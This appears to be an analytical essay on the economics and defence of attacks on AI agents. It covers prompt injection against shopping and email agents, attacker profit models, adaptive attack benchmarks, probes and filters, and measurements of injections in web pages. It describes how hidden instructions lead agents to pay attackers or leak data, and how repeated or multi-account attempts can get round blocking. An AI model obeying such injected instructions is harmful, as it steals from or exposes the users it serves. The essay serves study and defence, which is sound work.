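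The $3 spent to steal $500 excludes the cost of gaining control of a page on which the customer had already logged in. The researchers started with that control. The bank also asks for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient, which should have stopped a real thief, so getting the money out was again the hard part.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that using the language model for the password search would justify the extra cost if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing the false results cost nothing. They warned against generalising from this, since people emailed passwords more often when the Enron emails were written than they do now.

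Their forecast rested mainly on falling prices. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was better than the original GPT-4 at finding the Enron passwords and cost less than a hundredth as much. Another fall like that could make some of the unprofitable attacks profitable, provided victims' defences don't improve in the meantime.

### What has changed since then

A few months later, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues built a research prototype that used a language model to run an extortion attack after a break-in (*Ransomware 3.0*, 2025). The model surveyed the victim's files, picked out the sensitive ones, decided whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and wrote a personalized ransom note. One complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers estimated would cost $0.70 with OpenAI's GPT-5. That is about $30 per million tokens, ten times the rate in the bank test, so the estimate may be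 too high.

At 70 cents per victim, a criminal could afford to extort people who can pay very little. But this figure excludes the cost of breaking in, negotiating and collecting the ransom. The prototype, which ran on two free OpenAI models, was also unreliable. The models found between 63 and 69 per cent of the sensitive files on average. When the smaller model encrypted files, it followed the specified method correctly in only one run out of eight.

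Capable agents became cheaper to run during 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the launch of dots was limited partly because they needed so much computing. Two months later, the company added them to the Plus plan at no extra charge and credited efficiency improvements, according to Ortiz. Subscription prices are imperfect evidence of costs, since a company may accept losses to win customers. Still, an attacker who runs agents would benefit from similar efficiency improvements.

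In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. By May 2026, criminals had apparently used a model to find the flaw that Google's analysts reported in a popular server-administration program. This supports the claim that models are reducing the cost of skilled work, but not the prediction that criminals will turn to obscure programs, because these criminals chose a popular one, much as they would have done without AI.

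### From hacking in general to attacks on AI systems

These studies and cases show AI making hacking cheaper, but almost none of the targets were AI systems. To conclude that AI systems will face more attacks, we also need reason to think that the savings apply to attacks on AI systems and that criminals won't spend them on other targets instead.

Some of the savings seem to apply to attacks on AI systems. These systems run on ordinary software, so a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker get into them. A model can also write many versions of a prompt injection and try them out. And it can make a hijacked email assistant more profitable by reading the stolen mail for the attacker. In 2025 that reading cost tens of dollars per mailbox with the best model, which was too much to spend on every victim but not too much to spend on a company director.

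But AI makes other attacks cheaper too. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed where attackers were using AI. They found that AI-enabled attacks on software mostly remained in research settings, while those on people were already happening on a large scale. Fraudsters in Hong Kong took $25 million after using a deepfake to impersonate a chief financial officer on a video call. Criminals could rent FraudGPT, a chatbot for writing scams, for $200 a month.

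If AI halves the cost of fooling an employee and of fooling the employee's agent, a thief has no new reason to prefer the agent. Both attacks may become more common, but cheaper hacking won't by itself move criminals from one to the other. The growth in agents' authority could, because it raises the return on attacking agents in particular. The evidence about dots and Muse is therefore more relevant than the price of a language model to the narrower prediction that attackers will turn to AI systems.

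### Which stage of the attack gets cheaper?

The effect of AI on an attack also depends on which part of the work it does. If a stage accounts for a share s of an attack's total cost, and AI makes that stage k times cheaper, the new total as a fraction of the old one is

1 − s + s/k

If AI makes one stage of an attack ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 72 per cent if that stage was 80 per cent of the cost, but by only 18 per cent if it was 20 per cent. In the second case, even making the stage free would save only 20 per cent.

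*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposed a way to measure these changes, similar to how statisticians measure inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and the researchers wanted to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks.

They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack for the basket, including phishing and malware. They divided each type into stages, from research on the victim to the attacker's goal, such as copying files. They then used records of past break-ins and experts' estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that took the most time, effort or skill. They planned to test how much a model eased each bottleneck, judging by its speed, its success rate, how much skill the user still needed and how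 easily it could repeat the task on other victims. They would combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

The first test used an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. It succeeded at 40 per cent of tasks that involved avoiding detection and about 6 per cent of those that involved exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That result is now dated, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face little more than a year later.

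The framework is more useful than those early scores, but it has two gaps here. A solve rate doesn't measure how much money an attacker saves, so it has to be converted into a cost before it can go into the profit condition. Also, none of the seven types of attack is specific to AI systems.

To hijack shopping agents, an attacker has to write hidden instructions, put them where agents will read them, get the agents to follow them, get past any approval step and keep the money. AI can write the instructions for almost nothing, but a few sentences of plain English already took little effort to write. A large reduction in the attack's cost would have to come from another stage, such as finding instructions that agents follow or setting up convincing fake shops to receive the payments.

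### When both sides spend more

Defenders can respond to cheaper attacks by spending more on defence. Guo and colleagues model one attacker and one defender, who owns something worth V. The attacker spends C_A, the defender spends C_D, and the attack succeeds with probability p(C_A, C_D), which rises with the attacker's spending and falls with the defender's. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gains V and the defender loses it.

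The attacker expects to gain p·V and pays C_A, so the attack is worthwhile when

p(C_A, C_D) > C_A/V

For the defender, Guo and colleagues assume that an undefended object is certain to be lost. A defender who spends C_D still expects to lose p·V, so defending is worthwhile when

C_D + p·V < V, or p < 1 − C_D/V

When p is greater than 1 − C_D/V, the defender does better to accept the loss than to pay for defense. The paper's appendix uses a "less than" sign for this case too, which must be a mistake, since the same condition can't lead the defender both to defend and to give up.

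The assumption of certain loss is also too strong for most AI systems. An agent without a particular defence will still ignore some attacks. If an attack would succeed with probability p₀ without the defence, the defence is worth buying when

C_D < (p₀ − p)·V

Suppose V is $1,000, an attack costs $50 and a defence costs $200. The attack pays if it succeeds more than 5 per cent of the time. If attacks would otherwise always succeed, the defence is worth buying as long as it cuts their success rate to below 80 per cent. But if they would otherwise succeed only 30 per cent of the time, the defence has to cut that to below 10 per cent. If it cuts the rate to 8 per cent, the defence is worth buying even though the attack still pays.

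Real attackers and defenders rarely value the same thing equally. Guo and colleagues note that a theft can cost a company far more than the thief gains, for example by damaging its reputation. The conditions account for this difference by using the attacker's gain in the first and the defender's loss in the last. A company may therefore have good reason to pay for protection even against attacks that would earn the attacker very little.

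Guo and colleagues were most interested in how much an extra dollar changes the probability of success. An attacker should keep spending while each extra dollar adds more than 1/V to that probability, where V is the value of success to the attacker. In the invented case, 1/V is 0.1 percentage points. They expected AI to make each dollar spent on attack more effective before it did the same for defence. If both sides then increased their spending by the same amount, attacks would succeed more often.

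That conclusion comes from their expectations about AI, since the equations would work equally well the other way round. They gave several reasons for expecting attackers to gain first:

- Attackers can reuse defensive tools. A program that finds flaws so that a company can repair them will also find flaws for a criminal.
- Attackers can live with unreliable AI. A failed attack usually costs little, whereas a faulty automatic repair may break a working system.
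- Defenders are slow to install repairs. Hospitals took an average of 471 days, according to a figure Guo and colleagues cite, and attackers can use the published repair to work out what the flaw was.
- The two sides may find different flaws in the same software, so a defender can repair many of them and still miss the one the attacker found.

They thought the advantage could later pass to defenders. AI developers could give defenders early access to new models. AI could write and check repairs, and help prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Large companies can also afford more computing power and expertise than most criminals. As the remaining flaws became harder to find, attacks would cost more, and stricter law enforcement could add to that cost.

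These arguments apply unevenly to AI systems. OpenAI and Meta run their agents on their own computers, so they can install a repair for every user without waiting 471 days. They can also spread the cost of a defence over millions of users, while each attacker must recover the cost of an attack from a few victims. But Guo and colleagues found that most defences for systems built around language models protected only the model, and that no defence for agents came with a mathematical guarantee. Their forecast of an early advantage for attackers is plausible for agents, but more because reliable repairs would be lacking than because installing them would take time.

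### A campaign against shopping agents

An invented example shows how value, cost and resistance combine. Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on a web page with hidden instructions telling agents to make a payment. Of the agents that visit, N in number, a share o obey the instructions, a share a of those are able to pay, and the attacker keeps g dollars from each payment. If the campaign costs C, the profit is

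N × o × a × g − C

Suppose 100,000 agents read the page and 0.5 per cent of them, or 500, obey it. If 1 per cent of those can pay, the attacker receives five payments. At $100 each, the payments total $500, which is $500 less than the campaign cost.

Suppose users give more agents permission to pay, so that 20 per cent of those that obey the attacker can do so. The attacker then receives 100 payments worth $10,000 in total and makes a profit of $9,000 without improving the attack. If developers then make agents a tenth as likely to obey, the attacker receives only ten payments and breaks even. The table includes two other changes for comparison.

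| Situation | Agents that obey | Payments | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% obey and 1% of those can pay | 500 | 5 | $500 | $1,000 | −$500 |
| The same, but 20% can pay | 500 | 100 | $10,000 | $1,000 | +$9,000 |
| 20% can pay, but only 0.05% obey | 50 | 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| As in the first row, but the campaign costs $100 | 500 | 5 | $500 | $100 | +$400 |
| As in the first row, but a million agents read the page | 5,000 | 50 | $5,000 | $1,000 | +$4,000 |

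With 100,000 readers, $100 per payment and a cost of $1,000, the attacker breaks even when one reader in 10,000 both obeys and pays. Greater authority, wider use and lower attack costs make attacks more profitable, while better resistance makes them less profitable. For example, if the campaign in the third row cost a tenth as much, it would go from breaking even to making $900. AI progress can bring all four changes at once.

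An approval step, like resistance, reduces the share of attacks that succeed. If users refuse nine out of ten fraudulent purchases, the attacker in the second row is back to breaking even, although the agents are as easy to fool as before. Banks that reverse payments reduce the $100 instead.

The example assumes that whether an agent obeys is independent of whether it can pay, which may be wrong. Agents that run on the same model tend to obey the same attacker's instructions, so the 500 that obey might all belong to one product. If that product has no way to pay, the attacker earns nothing, even if many other agents have wallets. If the product can pay and the user's approval is easy to get, all 500 might pay, and the attacker would make $49,000.

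## Can defenders make AI systems too hard to attack?

In the hypothetical campaign against shopping agents, the attacker stopped making a profit once agents became a tenth as likely to obey the attacker's instructions. Developers have made real models more resistant by about that much, but stronger attacks have since undone some of these improvements.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens. For an agent, that sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as an email or a web page. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to trust the rules and the request more than the fetched text. The model learns this only as a tendency, so it may still treat a sentence in an email as a request from its user.

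Older software had a similar problem, and programmers found a reliable fix. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example in the surname box. A badly written website passes them to its database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the website's own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command, whatever it contains.

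This repair is hard to copy because a language model has to interpret an email to do anything useful with it. If a user asks an agent to deal with the requests in a colleague's message, the agent should follow instructions that someone else wrote. Whether it should obey a particular sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user intended, and the agent may not be able to tell either from the text.

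The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, called preventing prompt injection impossible in the general case but thought developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases. One of his readers objected that the paper he relied on was about jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. The reader also thought that a differently built model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That seems fair, because reading both in a single stream is a feature of current designs. It is good evidence that the weakness to prompt injection will last as long as those designs do, but weaker evidence about whatever replaces them.

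### Will better models solve the problem?

In the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI argued against expecting the weakness to disappear as models improve. It predicted that a system's worst-case reliability, meaning how well it does on inputs that an attacker has chosen, will continue to lag behind its average ability.

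The main evidence came from the board game Go. Researchers at FAR.AI trained a program that won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power that went into training KataGo. They had picked Go because they expected programs built to beat an opponent to be unusually hard to exploit. Letting KataGo search further ahead made the attack harder but didn't stop it.

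The essay also describes a "robustness tax", a loss of ordinary ability in systems built to resist attack. The best image classifiers of the time correctly classified about 91 per cent of ordinary pictures in a standard test. One of the best robust methods guaranteed a correct answer for 77.8 per cent of pictures if an attacker made extremely small changes, and for 54.6 per cent if the changes were slightly larger but still invisible to people.

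FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did), a 45 per cent chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35 per cent chance that they never would. "Solved" meant only that attackers could not cause a catastrophe. The problem would still count as solved if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into giving them 10 per cent more in a trade, which could be enough for many thieves to make a living.

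The opposing view is that scale and commercial pressure will make AI systems robust enough. More capable models tend to need fewer examples to learn a correction, and companies that sell agents have an incentive to supply those examples. A model then doesn't have to withstand every possible input, as long as developers fix its failures before they do much damage. FAR.AI accepted part of this argument in its essay, writing that greater ability often improves robustness and that many systems are vulnerable because they are still bad at parts of their task. KataGo, for instance, struggles with positions that require careful counting.

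The disagreement is largely about how far each correction generalises. Developers can get ahead of attackers if a model that learns to resist one attack also resists many others, but if it learns to resist only close copies, attackers can keep finding new attacks that work.

An experiment from November 2026 gives some support to both sides. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm retrained a small model on prompt injections that had worked against it. One automated tool had found 7,132 of these and another had found 4,282. The researchers then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks had already broken them. At worst, attackers hijacked 19 of the 40 tasks after training on the larger collection and 11 after training on the smaller one. The larger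 collection gave weaker protection in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools rewording a few tricks thousands of times.

They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the agent to check that each action served the user's request. Ready-made injections now worked less than half a per cent of the time on average. Attackers who kept revising their injections for about 250 tries still broke up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks. The training did not make the agent worse at ordinary tasks, as it completed 65 per cent of them, against 62 per cent before. So varied training generalised well, but not to everything a persistent attacker could find. The models were small, and larger ones may learn more from the same training.

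### What tests of the leading models show

Public competitions offer prizes to people who can get past a model's defences. In one, described by Zou, Lin and colleagues in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants sent 1.8 million prompt injections to 22 agents. More than 60,000 of the injections, about 3 per cent, worked.

The security company Gray Swan turns successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report from September 2026, describes a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something harmful that it can't undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. In July, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once.

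| Benchmark version | Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| July | Meta's Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given | 43.9% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
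| September | Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | 9.2% |

Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its models do best, but the method doesn't obviously favour them. It tested Claude without its safeguards against injection, while rival models ran as public services that may have had safeguards. It also left out models that had been attacked directly, because many of the attacks would have been tailored to them.

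Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded more than twice as often in the later version as in the earlier one, although the model was the same. The later version had new attacks and scenarios. Anthropic had also changed its set-up so that a filter passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8.

A benchmark like this includes only attacks that somebody has already found. An adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack to defeat it, may do much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Original evaluations of most of these defences had found that attackers succeeded close to zero per cent of the time, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

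Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an adaptive attack program from Gray Swan. In the coding test, Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. During 2026, Gray Swan built a stronger version by training it longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions against the same models, with and without probes that check fetched material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

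| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked almost safe against the older version of Shade, but the stronger version succeeded in nine out of ten attempts, so the earlier low success rate had depended heavily on the attacker's limited skill. Anthropic calls the new test "highly permissive" and doesn't regard it as a forecast. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly what task an agent will be doing, and they risk discovery each time they try. These are good reasons to expect lower success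 rates in practice, but they depend on the attacker's circumstances, which could change.

One safeguard made another less effective. Fable 5.1 has a filter that passes requests resembling hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the stronger test came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. However, the filter had already removed the requests that looked most suspicious, so the rest may have been easier to resist.

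Results also depend on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in one restricted coding test. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts worked, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 per cent of cases. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1 per cent.

The most encouraging result is for web browsing. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 web environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.7 per cent of attempts worked, compared with 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. With probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, none of the attempts on Opus 5 worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a hopeful conclusion from this, but 1,290 attempts can't rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 0.23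 per cent, a test of this size would still record no successes about one time in 20.

Progress has continued since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's most advanced models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. A company might choose Haiku for cheap, repetitive work, so resistance is no longer confined to expensive models.

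These results support the optimists' view for known attacks and FAR.AI's view for new ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for jailbreaks. Three recent Claude models resisted nearly all attacks that disguise a harmful request in a fixed way, and most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive.

More capable models are also not always more resistant to attack. The most capable version of GPT-5.6 resisted injection better than the less capable versions, but Sonnet 5 resisted Shade far better than the more capable Opus 5.

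### Why a low success rate may not be enough

An attacker who fails can often try again. The table shows the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − q)^n, for three values of q, the success rate per attempt. The last column instead shows the chance of success if attempts are unlimited but the defender notices 10 per cent of failures and blocks the attacker at the first one it notices.

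| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | No limit, but 10% of failures lead to a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

A model that resists 99 per cent of attacks gives little protection against somebody who can make 100 independent attempts. If defenders cut each attempt's chance of success to a tenth, the attacker needs only about ten times as many attempts to have the same overall chance.

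Tests of real models show how far the formula can overstate an attacker's chances. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time at the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, as the formula assumes, the rates would have been 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within 100.

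The Opus 5 results from July suggest why. In the computer-use test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts worked, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally weak, those successes would have been spread over about nine of them. Shade succeeded in about one of every 13 attempts in the weak scenario and in none of its attempts in the others. An attacker who doesn't know which target is weak therefore does better to try many different targets than to keep trying the same one.

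Independence also fails when an attacker sends the same injection to many people. Suppose the injection has a 1 per cent chance of working, and 1,000 agents read it. If the results are independent, about ten users become victims. If the agents all run on the same model and respond identically, there is a 99 per cent chance that no users become victims and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still ten, but an attacker can test an injection privately and release it only if it works.

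Blocking changes the calculation more than a modest improvement in the model does. Let d be the chance that the defender notices a failed attempt and blocks the attacker. Each attempt ends in success, with probability q, in a block, with probability d(1 − q), or in another try. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore

q / [q + d(1 − q)]

With q at 1 per cent and d at 10 per cent, the chance of success is 9.2 per cent, however patient the attacker is. But an attacker with many accounts, like the grey-market resellers of Claude, can start again from another account after each block, and with ten accounts the chance rises to 62 per cent. Someone who plants injections on web pages doesn't need an account, so the developer has to recognise the injection rather than block an account.

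A second layer of defence helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat its probes and its action filter separately. Lohn's calculation showed how much extra layers help when they fail independently, but the Shade results suggest that they may not. Probes cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 by four-fifths but against Sonnet 5 by only about a fifth, possibly because Sonnet 5 was already resisting most of the attacks that the probes could recognise.

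### Defences that do not rely on the model

A developer can also assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and limit what happens next.

The simplest limit is to give the agent less authority. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta proposed that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these three abilities in the same session: reading untrusted material, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. An email assistant normally has all three. If it can't send anything, an attacker will find it hard to extract the user's mail, but the user has to send every reply. An assistant that reads only mail from known contacts can send replies itself, but it can't answer a new customer.

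Separating untrusted content can preserve more of an agent's usefulness. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions two Microsoft methods. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, but still leaves the model to decide how to treat it. FIDES tracks where information came from and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a similar design, CaMeL, reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program and blocks any step that breaks its rules, such as sending a confidential file to an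 address that came from a stranger's email. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday jobs for agents, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without the defence.

Losing seven percentage points may be reasonable for a company that handles medical records. But somebody has to write the rules, and the design is awkward for jobs in which the agent can't plan until it has read the message. The design also can't verify that the message is true. If a forged invoice gives the wrong amount, the second model will extract that amount.

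Google protects its office software with both fixed rules and model training. Gavish lists rules that remove suspicious links, restrict which tools an agent can use one after another, and require the user's confirmation. Google can change these rules in a central configuration, so it can block a new attack faster than it can retrain a model. A rule that blocks a dangerous sequence of actions will also sometimes block a user who has a good reason for it.

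Asking users to confirm an agent's actions takes their time and relies on their attention. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user will see a malicious request about once every 200 days and, having approved thousands of harmless ones, may well approve it too. If the agent asked only about payments to new recipients or messages that contain private files, the user would be more likely to consider each request properly.

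A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, was more serious for users who had turned confirmation off. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that the flaw let another browser extension make the assistant read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high in severity, and critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. In that mode, the assistant did the reading silently. The assistant had failed to check whether a click came from the user. This was an ordinary software mistake, so a more resistant model would not have fixed it.

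Reversible transactions can limit the damage when other defenses have failed. A payment service could hold any payment to a new recipient for a day and let the user cancel it. In the invented shopping campaign, cancelling nine payments in ten would cut the attacker's average take from $100 to $10. Holds would also burden honest sellers, who would have to wait for the money or risk sending goods to a buyer who then cancels. Reversing a transaction doesn't help when the attacker steals information, such as a tax return, because the thief has already seen it.

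### Who pays when a defence fails?

People may not buy a defence that is worth its cost if someone else would suffer the loss. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, illustrated this with cash machines in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered a wave of fraud. American banks spent less on security and had less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

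Three parties can share the loss from an attack on an AI agent. The developer trains the model, a deployer may build a product on it, and the user trusts the product with their email or money. If an attacker steals the user's private messages, the user bears most of the harm, while the developer and deployer may lose some customers. Yet the user can't retrain the model and usually can't see how the product handles untrusted text.

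Guo and colleagues' condition for buying a defence can include this division. A company that bears only a share s of the loss will buy the defence only if it costs less than that share of the loss it prevents:

C_D < s × (p₀ − p) × V

Suppose a defence costs $10 per user each year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1,000 loss from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents an average loss of $20 per user, so it is worth having. But a company that would bear 30 per cent of the loss saves only $6, so it won't buy the defence unless its share rises above half.

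Anderson also pointed out that customers often can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay extra for security, and companies that invest in it are at a disadvantage. Published test results could help, but developers publish very different amounts. A VentureBeat comparison from spring 2026 found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent work and, for at least some tests, had shown how the results changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of work, based on known attacks. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. Customers could not have used these companies' documents to tell whose agent was safest.

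Deployers have some control over how hard their systems are to attack. A company that builds a customer-service agent can pick a more resistant model, add its own checks or withhold the ability to issue refunds, though each of these adds expense or inconvenience. The company has a strong incentive to accept that if a hijacked agent could give away its money in refunds. But if the agent leaks customers' addresses, most of the loss falls on the customers, and the company's incentive to prevent it depends on whether they find out and can leave or sue.

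Some victims have no relationship with any of the three. An attacker may hijack one person's agent and use it to send convincing scams to everyone in that person's address book. Anderson noted that people who would spend $100 on protecting their own computer would hardly spend $1 to stop others from using it to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, people who let an agent send email may switch off a confirmation step that mainly protects the people they write to.

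## How often are AI systems attacked outside the laboratory?

The value of a defence depends partly on how often attackers will test it. Nobody has counted every attempted attack on AI systems, but researchers have measured some by searching web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems and by setting up honeypots, which are decoy computers that record what visitors try to do to them. Both methods count attempts but don't show how many people suffered a loss.

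### Google's search of the web

Google based its April 2026 forecast partly on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. It first looked for phrases that are common in prompt injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Next, it used its Gemini model to assess what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed the results. Google needed the last two steps because most of the passages in early searches came from research papers and articles explaining prompt injection.

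Most of the real injections were not very threatening either. Some were pranks, such as invisible text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some website owners only wanted summaries of their pages to include extra context, which Google considered benign. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, and at least one of these instructions seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Some owners wanted to keep AI systems away, and one of them tried to lure the systems to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources.

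Google found only a few injections meant to steal data, and they were crude. The example it published was a website author's experiment. In 2025, security researchers described more advanced ways to steal data, but Google saw no significant use of them. A work-averse attacker would behave this way while older methods were still profitable.

Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, and if they were small, such as 25 and 33, the rise could easily be chance. Even if they were large, one website owner who copied an instruction onto hundreds of pages could account for the rise. The snapshots also vary in size, so unless Google corrected for this, the count could have risen simply because the February snapshot was bigger. One three-month comparison is weak evidence of a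 trend, though growth at this rate would triple the number of injections in a year.

### Eight pages in a million

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) published the absolute numbers that Google left out. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 suspicious phrases and found 27,860 matches. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them, partly by hand, they rejected more than half and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

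The injections were concentrated on 285 hosts, and the people running those websites had written 81 per cent of the injections themselves. Another 18 per cent came from people who supplied content to somebody else's platform, such as job advertisements. Fewer than 2 per cent were in comments and other contributions from ordinary users. The sample contained few cases of attackers planting instructions on a website that other people trust, which security researchers often worry about.

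Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They used these search engines only to find more examples, not to estimate how common injections are. The combined collection has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, but 54 templates, or basic wordings, account for 95 per cent of the injections. One template, which tells the model to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, about half of the total. It seems more likely that these hosts share an operator or software than that 1,000 people separately wrote the same attack.

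The researchers sorted the injections by apparent aim.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or degrading its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

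The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because one injection can have several aims. This overlap makes the largest category less alarming than it looks. Since there are only 2,042 hosts, at least 1,617 must have both disruptive and protective injections. On most of these websites, the owner was probably trying to stop AI systems from copying the content by making them produce rubbish, which is still an attack but very different from theft.

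A more dangerous group of 157 disruptive injections was meant to make the system run commands, such as one to delete a database. Of the 13 injections meant to extract data, nine targeted the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and four targeted other secrets. The researchers' list of attack aims has no category for payments.

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive and found that at least 5,672 had already contained an injection a year earlier. Among the addresses they searched, the number of pages with injections therefore grew by at most 71 per cent over the year. The true growth was probably lower, because this method misses pages that had an injection in 2024 and then lost it. Even 71 per cent is well below the tripling implied by Google's 32 per cent, although Google counted only malicious injections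 and did so a few months later.

### Do the injections work?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They gave each model the page containing each injection in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. They checked every answer by hand.

| Format of the page | Model obeyed the injection | Trial ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
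| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's complete response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

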